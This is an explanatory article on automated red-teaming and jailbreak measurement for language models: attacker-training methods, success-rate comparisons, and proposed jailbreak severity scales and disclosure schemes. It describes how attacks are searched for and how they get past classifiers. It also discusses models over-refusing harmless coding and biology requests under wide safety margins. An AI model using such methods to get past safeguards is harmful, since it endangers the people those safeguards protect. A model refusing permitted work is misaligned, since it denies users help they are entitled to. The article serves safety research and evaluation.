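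The most effective prompt may also be one that no user would write. Searches that use the target model's parameters to choose which characters to change often produce nonsense. Such strings matter for security because an abuser can copy one from a website, but they reveal little about the failures people could trigger in their own words. For this reason, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, looked only for well-formed questions.

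The usual way to keep prompts natural is to penalise the attacker for drifting away from ordinary language. Let π₀(*x*) be the probability that the attacker would have written *x* before this training. The training then maximises

average success − β × KL(π, π₀),

where the KL divergence measures how far the attacker has moved from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. The attacker with the highest score writes each prompt with a probability proportional to

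π₀(*x*) × e^(*p*(*x*)/β).

Suppose the untrained attacker asks for a rhyming review in 1 percent of its prompts and uses the working title in 0.1 percent. The elicitation probability is 0.6 for prompts that ask for a rhyming review, 0.9 for prompts that use the working title, and 0 for all others.

| β | Prompts with the working title | Prompts asking for rhyme | Other prompts | Average success |
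|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2% | 1.8% | 98.0% | 1.3% |
| 0.1 | 61.7% | 30.7% | 7.5% | 74% |
| 0.03 | 99.95% | 0.05% | almost none | 90% |

With a heavy penalty, the attacker writes varied prompts that rarely work, and with a light one it repeats the same prompt. The middle value works well here only because the untrained attacker already used both tricks fairly often. The penalty keeps prompts plausible but doesn't help the attacker find rare ones, because the formula leaves the ratio between the probabilities of two equally effective prompts unchanged. If a third trick works as well as the rhyme but was a million times rarer before training, it will still be a million times rarer afterward.

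### One model tests another

Perez and colleagues at DeepMind used one language model to write questions for a target model, and a classifier to estimate the probability that each answer was offensive. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, and Gopher also wrote the questions.

"Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models" first asked Gopher only for a list of questions to ask someone. Of half a million questions, 3.7 percent drew offensive replies, which gave 18,444 failures without anyone writing a test by hand. The paper then tried to raise the rate by showing Gopher questions that had worked, by fine-tuning it on such questions, and by reinforcement learning, in which Gopher receives a score for each question and becomes more likely to write the kind that scores well.

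When an attacker model was trained by reinforcement learning with a light KL penalty, more than 40 percent of its questions drew offensive replies, but 78 percent of the questions contained the word "invisible". The model had learned that asking the chatbot what it would do if it were invisible often worked, and it mostly repeated versions of that question.

Perez and colleagues also compared their questions with ones paid human testers had written to provoke a chatbot. The testers' questions were offensive 36 percent of the time, compared with 2.3 percent for Gopher's original questions and at most 19 percent for those produced with reinforcement learning, so people and models were probably finding different failures. The researchers advise testers to look at small groups of failures as well as large ones, because users may often ask a kind of question that the attacker seldom writes.

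### Keeping the best prompt of each kind

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), in *Rainbow Teaming*, built variety into the search itself. They made a grid with ten categories of risk, such as fraud, along one side and ten styles of attack, such as role play, along the other. Each of the 100 cells holds one prompt. The search then repeats four steps:

1. It picks a prompt from the grid at random and a different cell to improve, favouring cells whose current prompts are weak.
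2. A language model rewrites the prompt to fit the new cell. If the result is too similar to the original, the search discards it.
3. The target answers the new prompt.
4. A judge model compares this answer with the answer to the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt with the more harmful answer stays.

The search looks for the most harmful prompt in each cell separately, so one very effective trick can't fill the whole grid. The judge compares answers instead of scoring them because many prompts could get the top score on a fixed scale, leaving no way to rank them.

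After 2,000 rounds against small versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Llama 3, about 92 percent of the prompts in the grid got unsafe answers. The figure was 98 percent for Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B, two other open-weight models. The search did worse when it rewrote prompts only within their own cells, which suggests that a trick for one kind of harm often helps with another. These rates depend on GPT-4's judgment of which answers were unsafe. On a sample of 100 answers, it agreed with human judges 81 percent of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other (83 percent).

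But someone has to choose the rows and columns in advance, and a weakness that fits none of the ten styles has no cell of its own. *RainbowPlus* (2025) developed the grid search further, and *PersonaTeaming* (2025) added the rewriting of prompts from the point of view of invented characters, such as a political strategist or a stay-at-home mother. Without the grid search, prompts written using personas of expert red teamers succeeded 16 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent for RainbowPlus. Personas of ordinary users made the prompts more varied but less successful than RainbowPlus's. Combining personas with the grid search worked best, and *PersonaTeaming* reports that success rates rose by up to 144 percent over RainbowPlus with no loss of variety.

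### Rewarding new prompts

Reinforcement learning can also pay the attacker for trying something different. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, trained an attacker to maximise

harmfulness − β × KL + λ₁ × randomness + λ₂ × novelty,

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two extra terms count. A prompt is novel if it shares few phrases with the attacker's earlier prompts and also differs from them in meaning. Every repetition makes a prompt less novel, so the attacker eventually scores better by moving on. Making the attacker more random was much less effective on its own, since a random attacker can still return to the same few tricks.

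The attacker was GPT-2, a model with 137 million parameters. It found 196 prompts that drew replies a classifier rated as toxic from a Llama 2 chat model, which had produced none on a standard test. But the published examples make this result look weaker. One prompt was a question about the most important thing a child can do for a parent, and Llama's reply was that a child can't provide any form of support. The reply is silly, but the classifier gave it an 85 percent probability of being toxic. At least some of the 196 prompts seem to have drawn harmless replies that the classifier misjudged.

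*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) splits the task in two. A language model first produces a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether an answer meets it. The attacker then gets one goal at a time and makes several attempts at it. It earns a reward for success and, after the first attempt, for using a different style from its earlier attempts. To measure style alone, the researchers convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then remove the part that reflects the goal.

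The method multiplies the rewards, so a high score for variety can't make up for a success score near zero. It also has to penalise long prompts, because the attacker could otherwise make its prompts look more inventive by adding irrelevant text.

The table shows the results against GPT-4 Turbo. A variety score of 0 means that the prompts are identical.

| Method | Success rate | Variety of prompts | Variety of style |
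|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting an untrained attacker | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning for success only | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| With Hong and colleagues' novelty reward | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| With goals, one attempt per goal in training | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| With goals, several attempts and a reward for new styles | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

The last method succeeded 17 percentage points less often but produced much more varied attacks. The success column counts any unsafe answer, even one unrelated to the assigned goal. When Beutel and colleagues checked whether answers met the assigned goals, the rate was 15 percent for the attacker trained with one attempt and 3 percent for those trained with several. The attackers had mostly written whatever triggered OpenAI's general-purpose harm classifier, regardless of the goal. A developer could therefore learn little from the 79 percent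 success rate about whether the model would help with each harm on the list.

*DiveR-CT* (2024) reports that novelty rewards based on earlier prompts encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. Chowdhury et al. (2025) and Li et al. (2025) used reinforcement learning to find prompts that bring out disturbing behaviour, such as encouraging users to harm themselves. *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character* (Rahn, Qi et al., 2026) objects that such failures depend on a prompt's exact wording, so they are unlikely to recur even among a very large number of users.

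### Searching for categories of requests

Rahn and colleagues, most of them from a fellowship programme at Anthropic, search for categories of requests instead of single prompts. A category is a description in plain language, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." It covers every wording that fits the description. If a share *q* of all queries falls into the category, and a share *v* of those produces a bad answer, then *n* queries will produce

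*n* × *q* × *v*

bad answers on average. A category that accounts for one query in a million and fails 29 percent of the time would produce about 290 bad answers in a billion queries.

The researchers count an answer as bad if it violates one of twelve principles they drew from the constitution that Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. For example, the model should not be sexist or encourage illegal behaviour. Many of the users who run into these failures do so by accident. But if a category of requests reliably produces criminal advice, an abuser can also exploit it, because writing a request that fits the category takes no special skill.

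The search relies on several smaller models. To train them, the researchers collected 1.4 million real queries from public datasets and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each one with ten attributes, such as its language, topic and format. They then fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, on the results. One copy writes realistic categories, and the other writes realistic queries for a given category.

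They also trained a reward model for each principle, which scores how badly an answer violates it. The scores come from comparisons between pairs of answers. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the model's estimate of the chance that a judge would consider the first one worse is

1/(1 + e^(−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))).

To score a category, the researchers generate 16 queries, get one answer to each from the target and average the rewards. They then use one of two algorithms to find categories with high scores.

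The first, category-level reinforcement learning, trains the model that writes categories. It produces categories in pairs, and training makes the higher-scoring one of each pair more likely. The model that writes queries stays fixed, so the queries still resemble real ones even after long training.

The other algorithm, query-category iteration, doesn't train anything:

1. Write 240 queries from random categories, get the target's answers, and keep the five queries with the worst answers.
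2. Ask Claude 3.7 Sonnet what the five have in common. Its list of attributes becomes the new category.
3. Write more queries using different subsets of those attributes, along with some from random categories. Keep the worst five of the old and new queries, and return to step 2.

The subsets help isolate the attributes that matter. If the five queries are all requests in French for numbered lists about thrillers, the next round will include French queries on other topics and thriller queries in other languages. Each search settles quickly on one type of query, so the researchers run 15 in parallel from different starting points and take the best category.

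They compared both algorithms with trying random categories, allowing 102,400 queries to the target in each case. These are the average scores of the best categories for OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. Scores are comparable only within a row, because each principle has its own reward model.

| Principle violated | Random categories | Reinforcement learning | Query-category iteration |
|---|---|---|---|
| No support for AI ruling over humans | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
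| No encouragement of illegal behaviour | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
| No religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

In the second row, reinforcement learning scores about 4 points higher than random categories. According to the reward model, a gap that large between two answers means a 98 percent chance that a judge would consider the higher-scoring one worse. The researchers ran the same three tests on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma 3 and Qwen3. Across the twelve combinations of model and principle, reinforcement learning scored higher in seven and query-category iteration in five. Query-category iteration needed fewer queries to find a good category, which matters to a tester who pays per query.

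Without constraints, the algorithms often found requests that openly asked for bad behaviour. The best category for eliciting abusive language from GPT-4.1-mini listed more than ten attributes, including particular Spanish swearwords. A category that specific is not much broader than a single prompt, so searching for categories doesn't entirely prevent the narrowing seen in earlier methods.

Rahn and colleagues therefore trained a filter that scores how innocent a query looks, and gave the lowest possible reward to any query below a threshold. With a high threshold, only innocent-looking requests remain. A tester interested in abuse would lower it. The filtered searches covered seven models, including three from Anthropic, and turned up some odd failures:

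- GPT-4.1-mini recommended illegal weapons when asked for items useful for surviving in prison.
- Claude Opus 4.1 suggested serious crimes when asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, a market that is unofficial but legal.
- Llama-3.1-8B predicted that AI would rule humanity when asked in Chinese for a timeline of the distant future.
- Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China when asked for an essay on the Spring Festival.

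The researchers measured the rates of some of these failures. When asked in Russian for a set number of Paris's drawbacks, based on the arguments of tourists who had suffered from them, Claude 3.5 Haiku described migrants as a problem in 29 percent of its answers. Changing the language, the city, the request for a set number or the use of tourists' arguments lowered the rate. In the formula above, adding an attribute tends to raise *v* but never raises *q*, so the category with the highest failure rate may not cause the most failures after release.

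Rahn and colleagues suggest in a summary of the work that such failures may come from accidental associations. A developer trains a model on many separate datasets, and if one happens to combine a certain language, format and tone, the model may learn to connect those features.

The main weakness is again the judge. The algorithms search for high scores from a reward model, so they may find prompts it scores wrongly as well as prompts that make the target misbehave. The 29 percent figure came from asking GPT-4.1-mini a direct yes-or-no question, which is better evidence than a reward score. But GPT-4.1-mini also made the comparisons used to train the reward models, so they could share some errors. The researchers propose turning the categories into new training data to fix the failures, but haven't tested this yet.

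### How long experts need

Skilled human attackers can invent attacks that no grid or reward function covers. They also tend to look for universal jailbreaks, which are more valuable than a single bad answer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, and measures safeguards by how long the institute's experts took to find one.

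| Comparison | Quicker to jailbreak | Slower to jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | over 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | 5 hours |
| One model, other misuse and biological misuse | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| An open-weight model and a well-defended closed one | 20 minutes | 5 hours |

Models differ in their resistance to attack mostly because companies put different amounts of work into defending them. Using data from a public attack competition, the AI Security Institute found that a model's general capability explained only about 10 percent of the variation in resistance. Companies also defend the same model more heavily against some kinds of misuse than others. Biological misuse is among the most heavily defended areas, so a company can truthfully report strong safeguards while users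 post toxic answers from the same model online. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about this work at the institute, Davies says this is one reason public claims about jailbreaking seem to contradict each other.

Davies calls time to jailbreak a "pretty rough metric". It depends on what attackers already know as well as on the model. The jailbreak in the first row took only 10 minutes because a published attack worked, while the 7 hours were spent developing a new one. If someone published the new attack, the next person might need only 10 minutes to jailbreak the second model too.

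*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes the best defensive result so far. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that red teamers had found no universal jailbreak against its defences in over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, though they found narrower ones. Automated attacks have since beaten classifiers that had withstood long human testing. In April, UK AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours.

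The 1,700 hours are the total for everyone who tried and failed, and the six hours are how long one expert team took to succeed, so the two figures don't show that Anthropic's defences were nearly 300 times stronger. A hundred people who each spend 17 hours on attacks they already know may learn less about a model than one person who spends a week developing a new attack.

Some models can be jailbroken without such expertise. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, for the research non-profit FAR.AI. The model refused every direct request for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, so a test made up only of direct requests would have given it a perfect score. But three simple jailbreaks succeeded on 98 to 100 percent of the requests in every area. They took roughly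 15, 45 and 150 minutes of an attacker's time. Someone had posted the quickest one on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged.

FAR.AI has also tried measuring safeguards by how much it costs to break them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes software that recombines known attack techniques and runs the same tests on each model. A jailbreak counts as universal if it works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area. Finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimates that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

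Measuring the cost of an attack compares models against the same attacker, but the result applies only to that attacker. For some models, adding human expertise produced about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. FAR.AI also held back some of its attacks, so a skilled attacker could spend less than $14,000.

### Thousands of requests, four kinds of attack

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used automated attacks to test three Anthropic models on up to 7,826 harmful requests in ten areas, from privacy to child safety. An open-weight model without safeguards wrote the attacks. Five judge models from different companies then checked each apparent success, and Franco counted it only if at least four agreed that the answer was harmful.

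| Kind of attack | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trying many rewordings and building on the best | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Repeatedly revising a prompt after refusals (incomplete runs) | 7.7% | 4.7% | not tested |
| One persuasive rewording, with no feedback | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as ciphers | 0.17% | 0.04% | not tested |

Attacks that adapted to the target's answers did far better than fixed disguises, which almost never worked in about 47,000 attempts per model. The adaptive attacks usually needed few attempts. With the first method in the table, more than half of the successes against the two Fable models came in the first round.

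A single persuasive rewording worked on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, 18 times as often as on Fable 5, even though Fable 5.1 was better at resisting the first method on child-safety requests. Part of the gap may be due to the newer attacking model Franco used against Fable 5.1. He is more confident about the direction of the difference than its size.

### Why success rates from different studies are hard to compare

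A success rate depends on what the researchers divide by. Samvelyan and colleagues' 92 percent is the success rate among the 100 prompts that survived 2,000 rounds of selection, so it leaves out most of the failed attempts. Hong and colleagues counted every prompt their attacker wrote during training. Franco counted one attempt per request for the first method in the table and six for the disguises, one for each disguise.

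Allowing several tries also raises the measured success rate. In a separate experiment, Samvelyan and colleagues sampled four answers to each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if any of them was harmful, so a prompt with an elicitation probability of 0.3 would succeed 76 percent of the time. The last attacker in Beutel and colleagues' table succeeded on 79 percent of its attempts, but counting only the best of its ten attempts at each goal raises the figure to 100 percent.

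The judge can even change which model looks safer. Of the apparent successes that all five of Franco's judges reviewed, the strictest judge confirmed 20 percent and the most lenient 67 percent. If one judge's vote were enough to confirm a success, Opus 4.8 would have the highest overall rate on the two attacks that all three models faced, at 10.4 percent compared with 9.9 percent for Fable 5.1. If all five had to agree, Fable 5.1's rate would be three times that of Opus 4.8. Fable 5 has the lowest rate under every rule.

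Judges also need to read the whole answer. In a small sample of confirmed successful attacks on Fable 5.1, about a fifth of the answers began by refusing or sounding cautious, and most of these went on to provide what the attacker wanted. A judge that looked only at the first sentence would have counted them as refusals.

Refusals also complicate the comparison. Fable 5 gave no answer to 44 percent of the attack prompts, compared with 9 percent for Opus 4.8. Among the prompts each model answered, the first method in Franco's table succeeded about equally often, at 9.7 percent for Fable 5 and 10.1 percent for Opus 4.8. An abuser gets nothing from an empty reply, so Fable 5's lower overall attack success rate is a real advantage. But Anthropic could lose most of that advantage by making a later model less reluctant to answer, and users who find Fable 5 overcautious might well ask for that.

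FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, while Franco obtained 620 harmful answers from it. Both results can be right because they measure different things. FAR.AI counted a jailbreak as universal only if it worked on most requests about weapons or cyberattacks, whereas Franco counted every request for which an attack tailored to it succeeded, in any of ten areas. On his cybersecurity requests, the most successful method worked against Fable 5 only 0.6 percent of the time. To compare two models, a developer needs to use the same requests, attackers, number of attempts and judges for both. Even then, a stronger attacker may change the ranking.

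## Judging how serious a jailbreak is

A jailbreak can work perfectly and still give the attacker no new capability. If someone tricks the cinema's chatbot into revealing the ending of a film from 1941, they learn only what they could have read in any film guide. The same trick could do real damage if it reveals the ending of a film that opens next month.

A June 2026 dispute over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 depended on this difference. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), less capable models such as Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

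If so, the jailbreak was real but gave attackers almost nothing new. However, the result depends on how the testers ran the comparison. A weaker model might find a flaw only because someone pointed it to the right file, and Anthropic gives no details of the prompts or the number of attempts.

### Minor, narrow and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic sorts jailbreaks into three kinds. A minor jailbreak gets an answer that the classifier should have blocked but that is very unlikely to do harm. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviours. At the end of June, Anthropic considered every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 to be minor.

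Narrow jailbreaks are usually less serious than universal ones because many attacks take several steps. Suppose an attack requires five kinds of forbidden help, and an abuser has an even chance of finding a narrow jailbreak for each. The chance of finding all five is about 3 percent. A universal jailbreak would cover all five steps.

Definitions of a universal jailbreak differ in how much it must unlock. FAR.AI's definition covers only one area at a time, such as cyberattacks, while CNAS gives the example of an early ChatGPT jailbreak that worked on requests about hacking, weapons and sexual content. A company's statement that nobody has found a universal jailbreak is therefore hard to interpret unless the company defines the term. The statement also doesn't rule out several narrow jailbreaks that together unlock the same material.

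### The safety margin

In simplified terms, a safety classifier blocks requests whose danger score is above a threshold. Developers can set the threshold low enough to also block a safety margin of requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that makes a request look slightly less dangerous will then let through only requests just above the threshold, such as a request to find a vulnerability that other tools can already find.

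The margin is much less useful against a jailbreak that makes even the most dangerous requests look innocent. An attacker may also be able to build on a small breach, as the adaptive attacks in Franco's tests built on partial successes.

Because harmful requests are rare, a wide margin can block many more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it stops. Suppose a million coding requests include 100 harmful ones. With a narrow margin, the classifier blocks 90 of the harmful requests and 0.1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 1,000. With a wide margin, it blocks 99 of the harmful requests and 1 percent of the harmless ones, or about 10,000. The wide margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests but wrongly refuses about 9,000 more harmless ones.

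Anthropic gave Fable 5 a much larger safety margin than any of its earlier models. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. When the classifier blocks a request, a less capable model answers instead. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes this happening when Fable 5 was used to look for research on jailbreaks.

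The margin was even wider in biology. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that the model could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon. It says the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an August update that cut biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's tests.

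Anthropic found that the updated classifier still generally caught harmful requests, so most of what the first version blocked was probably harmless. Professional work in virology, toxicology and molecular design remained off limits.

Outside testers have also started to measure needless refusals. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones, so a model can't get a top score by refusing everything.

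### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

At the start of July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. It was working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Testers score each jailbreak on four axes.

| Axis | What it measures | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts |
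| Breadth | How many different targets or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many offensive tasks |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Finding it takes months of specialist work | It is already public |

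Capability gain depends on what the output adds to an attacker's knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponisation depends on how much the attacker needs to know about prompting AI models. Unreliable output lowers the gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 possible vulnerabilities and only three are real, the attacker still needs enough expertise to identify them.

Having to retry a jailbreak many times is less certain to stop an abuser, who can script the attempts. Testers who score a jailbreak as hard to use because it takes 1,000 attempts may be underestimating how serious it is, unless the developer's monitoring would catch someone making that many.

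The sum of the four scores determines the jailbreak's level: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) or CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one before. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives the example of a public prompt that switches off a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks, which is CJS-4, and a jailbreak that produces a standard attack from common tutorials, which is CJS-0.

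Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the danger by a fixed factor, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the original quantities. A jailbreak that works on ten times as many targets and is available to ten times as many attackers might then be a hundred times as dangerous, though its total would rise by only a few points.

This also helps explain why a score of zero for capability gain ends the scoring. If a jailbreak gives each attacker no added capability, the total gain is zero however many attackers use it. Without this rule, a famous prompt that unlocks only tutorial material could get a high total from the other three axes.

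A drawback of adding the scores is that a point for discoverability counts as much as a point for capability gain, so a secret jailbreak that greatly helps experts could get the same total as a well-known one that helps them a little. If somebody posted the secret one online, it could quickly become more serious, and developers would need to score it again.

The developer can raise the calculated level if the formula underestimates the danger, but can't lower it. Anthropic suggests three reasons for raising it: the output is especially dangerous, no fix will be available in the near term, or the jailbreak poses a greater risk when combined with other known jailbreaks. This rule prevents a developer from calculating a high level and then lowering it by arguing that the case is exceptional. The developer can still give low scores in the first place, though, and a zero for capability gain is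 enough to make the level CJS-0.

### The same output in 2021 and today

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a logging tool used by a huge number of programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers.

Anthropic imagines a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell in December 2021, and assumes that no other tool or model could do so at the time. This jailbreak is severe because it gives an attacker a new and dangerous capability. If a jailbroken model found the same flaw today, the jailbreak would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner now detects Log4Shell and the attacker would gain no new capability.

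The 2021 case also shows why the formula needs a way to raise the level. A technique that finds only one vulnerability, Log4Shell, would score zero for breadth. Under Anthropic's first reason for raising a level, a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software can justify a higher level even if the technique is narrow or unreliable.

### How CNAS would judge the same findings

CNAS proposed its own four axes a few days before Anthropic published the draft scale:

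- Universality is whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many prompts in one area or many prompts across several areas.
- Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a longer conversation or a long task that the model carries out as an agent.
- Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from material already available to severe harm otherwise out of reach.
- Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak.

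CNAS's "unlocks" axis is close to Anthropic's "capability gain", and its "diffusion" axis covers much of both "ease of weaponisation" and "discoverability". The two schemes could still rank jailbreaks differently. CNAS offers no formula for combining its axes, so assessors would have to weigh them case by case.

| Finding | Anthropic's scale | CNAS's axes |
|---|---|---|
| A public prompt works on almost anything but gives only information that is already available | CJS-0 | Low on unlocks, but high on universality and diffusion |
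| A jailbreak keeps working while the model carries out a long task, instead of failing after one answer | May score higher for ease of weaponisation | Higher on depth |
| A jailbreak unlocks one hacking task and many requests about chemical weapons | Low on breadth, because only cyberattacks count | High on universality |

The second difference has already come up in practice. CNAS reports that UK AISI first developed a Fable 5 jailbreak for single exchanges, then extended it to long agentic tasks within days. On CNAS's axes, the extension makes the jailbreak more serious even if it unlocks the same kinds of help. Depth probably deserves its own score, because an agent can carry out an attack that a human would otherwise have to perform step by step. Anthropic's zero-gain rule seems better for the first case, because without it a government might overreact to a famous but useless prompt.

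Neither scheme accounts for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model with access to a company's production systems than in a customer-service chatbot. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10, has a similar problem. A high score doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting the flaw or whether an attacker can reach the affected machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing its repair requirements on CVSS scores and now uses a decision method that considers more of the context.

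### Measuring harm against existing tools

Both schemes depend on comparing a jailbroken model with what attackers already have. The case for this comparison is strongest in cybersecurity, where the same abilities help defenders. If many models can find a vulnerability, blocking one of them does little to stop attackers and makes it harder for the software's owners to fix it. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* adds that the security of the ecosystem depends heavily on the weakest models attackers can reach. An abuser who wants something that several models can provide will use the one easiest to jailbreak.

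But an existing tool may be usable only by skilled people. According to Mitchell, a jailbreak can also count as severe under Anthropic's framework if it materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for an attack. Two testers could agree about what a model did but disagree about its capability gain if one has a professional hacker in mind and the other a teenager.

The baseline also moves, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose every new model makes attackers 20 percent more effective than the best tool already available, and testers consider a gain of this size minor. After ten releases, attackers are more than six times as effective as they were at the start, but no single jailbreak has scored high. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep". The Forum, an industry body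 whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, also warns that one irresponsible developer could shift the baseline for everyone.

0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a scoring scheme in which a jailbreak is more severe if it works on ten models than if it works on one. A scale based on capability gain could understate the severity of such a jailbreak, because each of the ten developers might argue that the other nine jailbroken models already offer the same help. All ten could then report a gain of zero, even though attackers had gained a great deal. To avoid this, the developers would need to agree not to count a jailbroken model as an existing tool until the other developers have had a chance to fix the same weakness.

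One reply to the objection is to measure every model against a baseline from a fixed date, such as 2023. The Frontier Model Forum sees problems with this too, because threats change for reasons unrelated to AI and a careful company could fall behind competitors that release similar models with weaker safeguards. In June 2025, its members took different approaches. Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its initial assessment of a model's risk, while Microsoft, Meta and Amazon compared models with what was already available. OpenAI allowed itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor had released a similar model without comparable protection. To do so, it had to confirm that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, make the change public and still keep stronger safeguards than the competitor.

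The two baselines suit different decisions. A developer choosing which of fifty reported jailbreaks to fix first needs to know what each one adds today. To decide whether AI is making attacks too easy, developers and governments need to know how much has changed since some fixed date. Scoring serious findings against both baselines would take more work, but it would reveal a gradual rise in risk.

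A higher baseline reduces the capability gain of the next jailbreak, but whether it makes people safer depends on why it rose. Finding Log4Shell is nearly harmless today because defenders have scanners and fixes for it. If the baseline rises only because a competitor has released a model with weak safeguards, attackers have a new tool and many of their targets may still be exposed.

### Who does the scoring

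Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, argue that developers have a reason to understate severity, because they like to advertise how well their models withstand red teaming. Developers often grade reports using rubrics that outsiders can't see, and one company's top-severity jailbreak may barely interest another. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, and says these developers listen to its findings but dispute their severity and decide alone when to fix them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) similarly criticizes companies' wider safety frameworks for sometimes lacking numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

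A public scale answers part of this objection because outsiders can apply it and challenge the developer's scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's draft for this reason. They also want researchers to be able to appeal to an independent expert. If a developer overruled the expert, its leadership would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics.

Others would give the job to an outside body. Longpre and Appel (2025), in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, propose a centre that would pass standardised reports to every affected developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's version would also grade the reports, notify governments and give developers a limited time to fix the problem before publication. They model it on CERT/CC, which has coordinated reports of software vulnerabilities since 1988.

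CNAS proposes that CAISI and the US National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other companies' models and assess its severity. This would provide an independent check on capability gain, the score a developer can most easily interpret in its own favour. Government testers wouldn't be assessing their own product, though they could still be wrong about what attackers already have.

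### Changes since July, and the gap in biology

Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reported in November that the Frontier Model Forum had proposed its own rating system, modelled on CVSS. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, so it has much in common with Anthropic's draft. The Forum's backing could help companies use the same terms, but its members develop the models that would be rated.

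Biology still seems to lack a public scale of this kind. In August, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote that researchers who report biological jailbreaks to OpenAI or Anthropic have to submit them for grading against a rubric they can't see. They suggest that developers writing a public rubric draw on existing standards, such as BioTIER. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results for biological and chemical misuse, covering 54 models in each area, but its main figure is the chance that one attempt breaks the safeguards. For Google's Gemini 4 Neon, that chance was 6.2 percent in biology and 5.7 percent in chemistry. A developer would also need to know whether the answers contained dangerous information that an abuser couldn't find elsewhere.

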